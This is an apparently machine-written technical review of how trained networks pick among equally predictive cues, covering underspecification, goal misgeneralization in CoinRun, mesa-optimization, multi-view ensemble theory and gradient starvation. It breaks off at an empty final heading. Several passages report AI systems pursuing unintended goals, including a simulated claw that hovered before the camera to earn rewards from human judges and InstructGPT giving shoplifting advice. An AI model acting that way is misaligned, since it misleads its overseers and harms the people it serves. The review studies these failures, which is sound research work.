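# Which of Several Predictive Cues a Trained Model Relies On, and Goal Misgeneralization

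## What it means for a model to choose among cues

The examples used to train a machine-learning model often contain several properties that predict the right answer equally well. A model that relies on any one of these properties passes every test made of similar examples. Which property it relies on affects its answers only in situations where the properties no longer occur together. This can happen to image classifiers, language models, and game-playing agents. In an agent, the result can be *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent acts skillfully in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

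The video game CoinRun supplies a simple case. A character starts at the left of a level, makes its way past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. Nothing else earns anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" then earn the same reward, and no amount of success in training shows which of the two an agent has learned. (When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it.)

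A *cue*, or feature, is any property of the input that a model can use to predict a label or obtain reward. The coin is the *intended cue*, the one the designers want the agent to use. The right-hand end of the level is a *proxy cue*, which agrees with the intended cue in training but can differ from it later. A level with the coin in the middle is a *conflict input*, because the two cues lead to different actions. *Distribution shift* is any change in the inputs between training and use, and it doesn't always produce conflict. If the scenery changes but the coin stays at the right, following either cue still leads to the coin.

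A model "chooses" or "prefers" a cue, in shorthand, if its outputs after training depend more on that cue than on another. Training changes numbers inside the model until its outputs are good.

### How training arrives at a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a game screen, into outputs, such as a probability for each label or action. A random number generator usually sets the *initial weights*. The generator starts from a number called the *seed*, which typically also determines other random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds are two random samples from the same training procedure.

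For a classifier, the usual measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. *Gradient descent* lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

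w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Each example changes the weights less as the model learns to label it correctly. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct label is proportional to one minus that label's probability, so it is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5.

Agents learn by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Like training to minimize a loss, it depends only on outputs and their consequences. If two rules give the same outputs on every training input, they have the same loss or earn the same reward, whatever the designer intended.

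### Underspecification

Training is *underspecified* when several rules fit the training data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. The disease spreads at a rate β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.6 with a D of 2 gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.2 with a D of 10. Pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

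Large networks show the same ambiguity. D'Amour's group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

The pattern persists in recent models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition language model six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings from the collection used in training, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On another collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on the first collection had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs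 began from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. When the researchers turned dropout off, most of the variation in the fairness measures they checked remained. Both experiments show that models with nearly identical test scores can follow different rules, but neither identifies the cues on which the models differed.

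A model may also rely on a proxy because the proxy carries information that the intended cue lacks. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. In their example, a classifier of skin lesions relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would have predicted the labels less well. In such cases, one expects every well-trained copy of the model to have the same defect. In the coin game, by contrast, the intended cue is sufficient and the proxy adds no information.

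Variation between seeds is evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence against it. The CoinRun agents moved right under several seeds, although their training fit both moving right and reaching the coin. A strong enough bias toward one rule can lead every seed to learn that rule, which hides the ambiguity.

### Why equally good rules are not equally likely

Many settings of the weights compute the same rule, and some rules have far more such settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the probability of random weights computing a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls steeply as functions become more complex. Gradient descent may add its own bias toward some rules, since it follows a particular path from a particular starting point.

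Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer and the architecture each contribute to how a model generalizes. Pakman's group compared gradient training with random sampling of networks that fit the training set perfectly, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Gradient training did better on new images, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data accumulate. The sampled networks were small and their weights could take only two values, so I would not extend the finding to large models without further evidence.

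Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a tidier account, in which a network behaves like a program that compresses its training labels. The favored rule has the lowest total cost:

cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label because the rule predicts it imperfectly. If two rules predict the training labels equally well, they have the same D, and the simpler rule should be preferred at any N.

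What counts as simple depends on the network, however. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort strings of parentheses into two classes. Every positive example had as many opening as closing parentheses and was also properly nested. Every negative example failed on both counts. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tried conflict inputs, strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting:

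- 66 networks labeled every conflict input by counting. Of these, 61 had one layer, five had three layers and none had two.
- 28 networks followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the conflict inputs. All of them had two or three layers.
- 18 one-layer networks went by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

Most of the rest fell in between. These shares partly reflect the mix of designs the researchers picked, so they are not the odds for any single design. Even within a single design, changing only the random initial weights, or only the random order of the data, shifted accuracy on the conflict inputs by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

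### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbors

In an agent, the rule that training produces can amount to a goal. Langosco and colleagues call the rewarded goal the *intended objective* and the goal that the agent appears to pursue the *behavioral objective*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because its behavioral objective differs from the intended one. Their formal definition requires that the agent earn low reward and that its path be more probable under a policy that seeks some reward than under a fixed policy with no goal.

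*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Both definitions concern behavior, and neither requires the model to represent a goal explicitly.

An agent that blunders into enemies or gets stuck when the coin moves shows a *capability failure* instead. In a small grid world, Langosco's group applied their test to an agent that walked to where its goal used to be, and found a 0.9999 probability that its path was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The distinction matters for remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with learned models of the world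 and of reward. A better world model should reduce blunders, but if its reward model is biased, the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

*Reward misspecification* is a fault in the reward itself. Ngo's group cite a simulated claw that human judges were supposed to reward for grasping a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, and the judges rewarded it. By contrast, an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on a correct reward.

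*Mesa-optimization* concerns the mechanism inside the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A CoinRun agent would be a mesa-optimizer if it searched for routes to the right-hand wall, but not if it had only reflexes that carried it rightward over obstacles. Its goal would be equally wrong in either case. Shah's group describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco's treat the two as distinct. The second view fits the original definition better, since a mesa-optimizer's objective can agree with the training objective in every situation.

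### From classifiers to agents

Older research on classifiers studies the same problem under the name *shortcuts*, which are proxy cues that a model prefers because they are easy to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that distinguished stars from moons by their location in the image, whereas a person would have used their shape. As in the coin game, the two cues agreed throughout training, so something other than the training score determined which one the network used.

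Shah and colleagues count such classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. They interpret a network that responded to rulers in photographs of skin lesions as having the goal of detecting rulers. Langosco's group are more cautious, because it is hard to say whether a goal or a capability has failed in a classifier.

Some findings about classifiers may not hold for agents. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so its training data change as it learns. It may also encounter a proxy goal more often than the rewarded event, which gives the proxy an advantage with no obvious counterpart in a fixed set of labeled images. Each finding therefore needs to be tested on agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides one encouraging sign that findings can carry over. Its maze agents learned less about a new feature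 of a goal when they already valued another feature. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with *gradient starvation*, an effect known from classifiers in which one cue loses its learning signal once another already classifies the examples correctly.

### What proofs, experiments and case reports can show

A proof can show that a wrong goal is possible under stated assumptions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply in another situation. An agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere is then optimal throughout training but does very badly in that other situation. If training may return any capable agent that is optimal on the training situations, it may return this one. The argument is sound, but it does not establish how often this happens, because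 the assumption leaves out the biases that make some rules more likely than others.

The theory behind those biases is weaker. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why networks generalize well and finds that they all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data. The explanations lack a proof connecting this kind of simplicity to generalization.

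In a controlled experiment, the researcher builds both cues into the data, varies one factor at a time, and counts how often the trained models follow each cue when the two conflict. But these setups are artificial. Shah's group point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

Case reports describe systems built for other purposes, and the cause of the behavior is often unclear. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah's group suggest that it had learned to be informative even when the information is harmful, because few of its training questions were harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the harmful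 answer, the feedback was at fault and this is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

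## Theory of equally useful cues: how random initialization decides

The simplest case for a theory of cue selection is one in which two cues are equally useful, so the data favor neither. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) works out what gradient descent does in that case. The paper starts from a puzzle about *ensembles*, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Copies of one network that differ only in their seeds usually reach 100% training accuracy and almost the same test accuracy as each other, yet their average is clearly more accurate than a typical copy. If all the copies had learned the same rule, averaging would change nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that the copies rely on different cues, and that the random initial weights determine which cues each copy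 uses.

### Two classes and four features

In *multi-view* data, each class has several features, called views, and any one of them is enough to identify the class. A car is recognizable by its headlights, its wheels or its windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

Allen-Zhu and Li introduce the theory with two classes and four features. Features v₁ and v₂ are the views of class 1, and v₃ and v₄ are the views of class 2. In each class:

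- 80% of the examples contain both views at full strength.
- 10% contain only the first view.
- 10% contain only the second view.

Every example also contains one view of the other class at a tenth of full strength, much as a car's headlights can look a little like a cat's eyes. The rest of the input is random noise.

Gradient descent quickly learns one view per class, say v₁ and v₃. The network then correctly classifies the 80% of examples that show both views and the 10% that show only the learned view. Once it classifies these examples by a wide margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% show only v₂ or v₄. They are too few for the network to learn another view from, so it memorizes them using the noise specific to each example. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90% because new examples contain different noise.

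The network has ample capacity to learn all four features, and using them all would give it 100% accuracy on both training and test data. But after it learns the first view of each class and memorizes training examples, almost no loss remains, so it does not learn the second view.

### The formal setting

The theorems concern a classification problem with k classes, where k is large. Each input consists of k² patches, like the small squares into which a convolutional network divides an image, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. Every class has two views, which are directions in this d-dimensional space, and all 2k views are at right angles to one another. In a multi-view input, both views of the correct class appear in a few patches each, with a total weight of at least 1. Views of other classes appear occasionally, with a total weight of at most 0.4. All patches contain noise.

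A share μ of the inputs are single-view, meaning they contain one view of the correct class at full weight and only a weak trace of the other. Because μ shrinks as a power of k, single-view inputs are far rarer than the 20% in the introductory example. The proof therefore covers cues that almost always occur together.

The network assigns m neurons to each class. Neuron r of class i has a weight vector w_{i,r}, and its response to a patch x_p depends on the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. The score for class i is the sum of these responses over all its neurons and all patches:

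F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p R(w_{i,r} · x_p)

R is a smoothed version of the ReLU, a standard function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With a small threshold h, it is:

- R(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0
- R(z) = z⁴ / (4h³) for z between 0 and h
- R(z) = z − ¾h for z ≥ h

The middle line matters most because, for small z, the slope of R grows as z³. A neuron that responds weakly to a view therefore receives much less gradient from it than a neuron that responds a little more. The proof also works with other powers q ≥ 3 in place of the fourth.

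Theorem 1 concerns a single network trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. With probability approaching one as k grows, the network labels every training example correctly and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. It classifies multi-view inputs correctly but fails on about half of the single-view inputs, those that show the view it has not learned. Networks trained from different seeds miss different views but have nearly the same test error. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour's group trained fit this pattern, although that experiment does not show that missing views were the cause.

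The proof also explains how the network memorizes the exceptions. An input that shows the unlearned view still contains a weak trace of the learned one. This trace activates the neurons that already respond to the learned view, and gradient descent fits those neurons to the random noise in the same patches. In a space of many dimensions, the noise in one input is almost at right angles to the noise in any other, so the network can memorize one input without disturbing the rest.

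### The lottery-winning set

Two quantities determine which view of a class the network learns. The first is the initial alignment Λ, the largest positive inner product between the view and any of the class's m neurons before training. The second is the strength S, which averages the fourth power of the view's weights (or the q-th power, in general) over the multi-view training examples of the class. View a belongs to the *lottery-winning set* if

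Λ_a ≥ Λ_b × (S_b / S_a)^(1/(q−2)) × (1 + 1/log² m)

where b is the other view of the same class. The last factor is a small safety margin. At most one view per class can satisfy the condition, and with a probability that approaches one, one of them does. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if a is in the set, the network never learns b: its alignment with b stays close to the tiny initial value throughout training.

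S depends only on the data, and Λ only on the data and the initial weights, so both can be calculated before training. In this idealized setting, one could therefore predict from an untrained network which cue it will come to use. Most of its neurons do not affect the outcome, because only a small group, whose size grows as a power of log k, starts close enough to the largest alignment to learn anything useful about the class.

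### Why a small head start is enough

A simplified calculation shows where the winning condition comes from. Take a single view, treat training as continuous, and ignore noise and the other classes. With q = 4 the gradient is proportional to the cube of the alignment L, so L grows as

dL/dt = S × L³

If L starts at L₀, the solution is

1/L² = 1/L₀² − 2St

For a long time L barely moves. Then it shoots upward as t approaches

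t = 1 / (2 S L₀²)

In the actual network, the growth slows again because R becomes linear above its threshold and the network soon labels the examples correctly. The view with the larger S × L₀² is the first to grow rapidly. A view with 1.5 times less strength can therefore still be first if its initial alignment is more than √1.5 (about 1.22) times larger. This is the formal condition for q = 4 without the safety margin.

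The cube also turns a small initial difference between views into a large one. Suppose that two views are equally strong and start with alignments of 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.024. The network now correctly labels the examples that show both views, so the gradient fades and the second view's alignment stays near 0.024, an instance of gradient starvation.

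If L grew at a rate proportional to L instead of L cubed, the two alignments would keep their original ratio of 1.1 and the network would learn both views almost equally. The winner-takes-all result therefore depends on how R behaves near zero. The proof does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which has a constant slope for all positive inputs.

By the same calculation, random initialization gives two views similar chances only when they are nearly equal in strength. If one is modestly stronger, most runs learn that one, especially in wide networks. Width matters because a view's initial alignment is the largest of m random numbers, and such maxima vary less, relative to their size, as m grows. If one view is 1.5 times as strong as the other, the network learns the weaker view in about 19% of runs with 100 neurons per class but in only about 3% with 10,000. Strength depends on the fourth power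 of the weights, so a view needs only about 11% more weight to be 1.5 times as strong. Allen-Zhu and Li prove only that the weaker view's chance is at least some negative power of m, which is compatible with these figures.

### How ensembles and distillation recover the missing views

Each seed independently determines which view of a class a network learns. If both views are equally likely, ten networks all learn the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Otherwise, the average of their outputs responds to both views. By Theorem 2, an ensemble whose size grows only as a power of log k has a test error of at most 0.001μ, compared with about 0.5μ for one network.

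*Knowledge distillation* trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. By Theorem 3, a student with the same architecture as one member of the ensemble, trained on the same examples, also has an error of at most 0.001μ. One network can therefore learn all the views, although it does not learn them all when trained on the labels alone.

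The additional information comes from the faint traces. Suppose an input of class 1 contains a trace of v₄. A teacher ensemble that has learned all four features scores the two classes in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student network that has learned v₃ but not v₄ gives class 2 a score of zero. This output fits the true label but differs from the teacher's, so the student can match the teacher only by learning v₄ as well.

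In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a single network of the same design as the student. Theorem 4 adds the assumption that the two views of each class are about equally strong, and bounds the student's error at 0.26μ. The student first learns from the labels, then from a teacher trained with a different seed. Before this second step, the two networks have learned different views in about half of the classes and the same view in the rest. Together they have learned about three quarters of all views, so the student still misclassifies about a quarter of the single-view inputs.

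### Tests on photographs

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They trained ten copies of each of several ResNet versions, using different seeds, and measured the following test accuracies.

| Network | Single network (mean) | Ensemble of ten | Summed networks trained jointly | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
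| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four networks) | 83.81% | 83.56% |

Joint training tests whether an ensemble's advantage comes from its size, since ten networks have ten times as many weights as one. When the researchers added up the outputs of ten ResNet-34s and trained the sum as one large model, it did worse than a single ResNet-34. According to the theory, this happens because the networks share one loss, so the learning signal fades for all of them as soon as any of them has learned a view that labels an example correctly. The networks therefore don't get independent chances to learn different views.

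They also compared these results with models that never learn new features and only adjust the weights on a fixed set of random ones. For these models, the ensemble's size did explain its gain. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, an ensemble of one type of these models reached 73.29%, and joint training reached 74.71%. A student of the ensemble scored 68.82%, no better than the best single model at 69.15%. Successfully distilling an ensemble into one network therefore seems to depend on learning features.

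The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. In the theorems, an ensemble removes nearly all test errors. The ResNet-34 ensemble removed about 18% of them, so most mistakes on CIFAR-100 must have causes other than a view that one seed learned and another missed. Under the theory, a student distilled from the ensemble should also match it, but the ResNet-34 student recovered only about 40% of the ensemble's gain, and the ResNet-28-10 student about 72%. Ten ResNet-34 students, each distilled from the same ensemble, averaged 73.57% accuracy, and an ensemble of those students reached 75.60%. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that this is no better than the original ensemble. But combining the students still added two points, and it would have added little if each student had learned every view.

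The researchers tested whether real images contain several sufficient views by training new upper layers on only some of the channels output by an early or middle part of a trained ResNet. In one ResNet-28-4, using an eighth of the 64 channels lowered the accuracy of single models only from 79.10% to 76.88%. The accuracy of an ensemble of eight such models fell from 82.64% to 82.24%.

The small loss for single models is good evidence that the channels are redundant. The ensemble result is weaker evidence, because each of the eight models received a different eighth of the channels, so together they had all of them. In another condition of the same experiment, every model received the same input, with channels averaged in groups of eight. Single ResNet-28-2 models did about equally well with an eighth of the channels (69.21%) and with the averaged channels (68.85%), but the ensemble reached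 78.20% when its models received different channels and only 72.90% when they all received the averaged ones. A channel is also not the same thing as a view, since several channels may respond to the same headlight.

The most direct evidence about cues comes from heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. For the same photographs of cars, ResNet-34s with different seeds relied on different parts of the car. These examples illustrate the kind of variation the theory predicts, but they don't show how often it happens.

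### Data without views

If random initialization were enough to make ensembles useful, ensembles should help on any kind of data. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li generated inputs from Gaussian distributions, which have no built-in views, and labeled them with small random networks. They varied the labeling network, the label noise and the design of the learner, but ensembles of ten networks barely helped. In one typical case without label noise, the best single network reached 68.9% and the best ensemble 69.0%.

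Comparing an ensemble with the best of ten networks, instead of the average one, makes the ensemble's gain look smaller. The single networks' accuracies typically had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the best of ten random draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The comparison may therefore hide a gain of up to about 1.5 points, well below the 5.2 points that the ResNet-34 ensemble gained on CIFAR-100. The experiment shows that different seeds are not enough for ensembles to help and that the structure of the data matters. It is weaker evidence that the relevant structure is views, since photographs differ from Gaussian noise in many other ways.

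### A challenge from repeated self-distillation

A natural consequence of Theorem 4 seems to be that a student that combines its own views with its teacher's should become a better teacher, and the next student should then learn still more views. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for three rounds of self-distillation, with and without heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and with three different weights on the true labels.

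The first round raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, but only two combinations improved in all three rounds. In a typical case, a ResNet-18 went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Pham's group also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks. Larger ensembles produced better students, but the ensemble always outperformed its student. They conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

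Theorem 4 covers only one round of distillation, and Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that further rounds add very little. Even if each round contributed a new random draw of views, the share of views still missing would fall from a half to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, so each gain would be half the previous one. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the expected second gain would be about 0.11, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. But the ResNet-18 lost 0.22 points in the second round, which a small expected gain does not explain. A likelier explanation is that students copy their teachers' views incompletely, as the CIFAR-100 results suggested, and so would lose some views in each round while adding others. The theory's account of what single networks learn would still hold, but Theorems 3 and 4 would overstate what distillation can transfer in practice.

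Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to *flatter minima*, weight settings around which the loss rises only slowly. Their CIFAR-10 students were generally flatter than their teachers, but flatness did not correspond closely to accuracy. A network trained with a method designed to find flat minima reached 96.25% accuracy, higher than their ResNet-18 students, even though the students were flatter. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy rose from 95.23% to 95.94% with the first student, which was sharper on both of their measures. Flatness doesn't identify the cues a network uses, so both explanations could be partly right. The dispute is about how students improve on their teachers, so it has little bearing on Theorem 1 or the evidence that different seeds learn different views.

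### When training sometimes removes a view

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, extend the theory to training on randomly altered images. Cropping an aircraft photograph, for example, may cut off the tail and leave the nose. In their model, the alteration has a fixed probability of greatly weakening one view of the correct class. They prove that a network trained this way learns both views of every class and labels nearly all single-view test inputs correctly. The same network trained without alterations learns one view per class and mislabels about half of the single-view inputs, as in Theorem 1.

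Weakening one view makes many multi-view examples nearly single-view. These examples are then too common for the network to fit as exceptions, and a network that relied on only one view would keep incurring loss on them. Whether the network learns the second view therefore depends heavily on how often that view appears alone in the training data.

On CIFAR-100, random cropping raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 63.69% to 69.27%, and masking a square of each image raised it to 66.86%. These gains are consistent with the theorem, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the networks learned more views. The theorem is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which Allen-Zhu and Li already used random cropping and masking to train their CIFAR networks, yet the ResNet-34 ensemble still gained more than five points. If cropping and masking had made every network learn every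 view, combining the networks would have added little accuracy. Perhaps ordinary cropping removes whole views too rarely, or the seeds differ in ways that the two-view model does not capture.

Other researchers have applied the multi-view assumption to different kinds of training. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) uses it to study learning from both labeled and unlabeled examples. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses it to study training on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, with 60% of the examples showing both views and 20% showing each view alone. Because both papers start from the assumption, their results add little support for it. However, the FixMatch paper includes heat maps in which separate parts of a car, such as its lights and wheels, contribute to recognition, and Li,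 Pan and colleagues present similar maps for the nose and tail of an aircraft. The aircraft maps come from a single pretrained ResNet-50, so they suggest both that photographs contain several usable views and that one network can sometimes learn more than one of them.

### Reading the views as intended and proxy cues

Allen-Zhu and Li studied the accuracy of classifiers, and both views in their setup are legitimate signs of the class. Applying their work to goals by calling one view "intended" and the other a "proxy" is an inference. It is reasonable for training, because the designer's intentions do not affect the loss. If the two cues were equally strong and almost always occurred together, about half of the random seeds would produce a network that learns the proxy for any given class, and test scores would hardly differ between seeds.

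The inference is less secure when applied to the trained model's behavior. Theorem 1 concerns inputs in which one view is nearly absent, whereas goal misgeneralization appears on conflict inputs, where both cues are present. Suppose that v₁ and v₃ are the intended cues for classes 1 and 2, v₂ and v₄ are the corresponding proxies, and an input contains v₁ and v₄. A network that learned both intended cues answers class 1, and one that learned both proxies answers class 2. If the draws are fair and independent, each of these happens in a quarter of runs. In the remaining half, the network learned one intended cue and one proxy, so it responds to either both cues in the input or neither, and the theory gives no clear prediction.

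With more classes, a network becomes very unlikely to prefer the same cue for all of them. A network with 100 classes would typically learn the intended cue for about 50 and the proxy for the others, which resembles a collection of separate habits more than a goal. This happens because each class in the theoretical model has its own views and neurons. In CoinRun, by contrast, the right-hand end of the level is a single cue that bears on nearly every action, so one random draw at initialization could settle much of an agent's behavior.

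The cues in CoinRun also don't seem to have been equally strong. If they had been, about half of the agents should have followed the coin, but agents trained with several different seeds moved right. Under the theory, this would require the proxy to have the greater strength S. If the proxy appeared with twice the weight of the intended cue, it would have 16 times the strength, and the agent would learn to rely on the intended cue only if that cue's initial alignment were four times larger. Random weights almost never produce such a difference in a network with many neurons.

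## Theory of unequal cues: why learning one cue stops the learning of others

Cues in real data are usually unequal in strength, as the two in CoinRun seem to have been. A model with only two weights can show how the stronger cue comes to dominate and why the weight on the weaker cue then grows so little.

### A linear example

Suppose that each label y is either +1 or −1 and that each input consists of the two numbers (3y, y). The sign of either number gives the label, so both cues are perfectly predictive, but the first is three times larger. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Its *margin* m is the output multiplied by the label, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence:

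m = 3w₁ + w₂

The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = 3g and dw₂/dt = g, where g = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor g is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂. The model multiplies the larger weight by the larger input, so the first cue contributes nine times as much to the output as the second. In general, cues of sizes a and b contribute in the ratio a² to b².

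When the margin reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the cues contribute 4.5 and 0.5. By then g is 0.0067, or 0.7% of its maximum, and training has nearly stopped. On the conflict input (3, −1), the output is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so the model assigns 98% probability to the label that the larger cue indicates. On the input (0, 1), which lacks the larger cue, it assigns only 62% probability to the right label.

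The smaller cue's weight would grow faster if the model were trained on that cue alone, with inputs of the form (0, y). After the same amount of training, it would be 2.6 instead of 0.5. After a thousand times as much training, it would be 9.6 alone and 1.2 alongside the larger cue. Learning the larger cue therefore slows the learning of the smaller one without stopping it, and the smaller cue's weight approaches one tenth of what it would be alone.

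This graded reliance differs from the all-or-nothing outcome in the multi-view network, where a small initial advantage determines which cue the network learns. In the linear model, growth rates depend only on cue size. Random initial weights of about 0.1 are too small to reverse an output of 4, so the model gives the same answer on the conflict input for every seed.

### Where the term comes from

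*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a case in which cues differ in frequency. Every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction λ also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either identifies the class.

The researchers stop training once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. They prove that the network's log-odds for the class when it is given only the rarer feature are at most λ times its log-odds when it is given only the common one, under assumptions that keep the two classes from interfering with each other. If the network is 99.99% confident about the common feature, its confidence in the rarer one is at most 72% when λ is 0.1, and at most 52%, barely better than chance, when λ is 0.01.

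Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network labeled all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They attribute this to the brightness cue being more frequent than details such as whiskers. But brightness affects every pixel and is much easier to compute than an animal's shape, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cue's frequency or its ease of learning caused the result.

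### The formal definition

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from frequent cues to strong ones. Its example is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, almost no loss remains to train it to play chess.

Their theory concerns a *linearized* network, one so wide that its weights barely move during training. The outputs on the training examples are then a linear function of the weights:

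ŷ = Φθ

Here θ lists the weights, measured from their initial values. Each row of Φ is the gradient of the output on one example with respect to all the weights. The researchers multiply each row by its example's label, +1 or −1, and factor the result by *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into patterns at right angles to one another:

YΦ = U S Vᵀ

A *feature* is a column of V, a direction in weight space. The matching entry s of the diagonal matrix S is the feature's *strength*, and the matching column of U gives the amount of the feature in each example. The network's *response* to feature j, z_j, is the sum of its margins on all the examples, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.

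Feature i *starves* feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, strengthening one feature leaves the network responding less to the other.

Features in this sense need not match the cues a person would name. In the linear example, every row of YΦ is (3, 1), so the decomposition yields a single feature that combines both cues. One cue can starve the other under the formal definition only if their proportions vary across the training data.

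Theorem 2 covers two features and, in effect, two groups of examples, each containing mostly one feature and a small amount δ of the other. If feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2, because feature 1 also helps a little in classifying the second group. As feature 1 gets stronger, the network labels that group more confidently, so the group contributes less of the gradient from which the network would learn feature 2.

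The proof assumes two classes, weak coupling between the features, and a small penalty on weight size. It also uses an approximation that holds when the network is already confident. The most restrictive assumption is that the network is linearized, which fixes its features before training starts. The theorem therefore describes only how a network comes to weight existing features, while the multi-view theory describes how it acquires them.

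### Spectral decoupling

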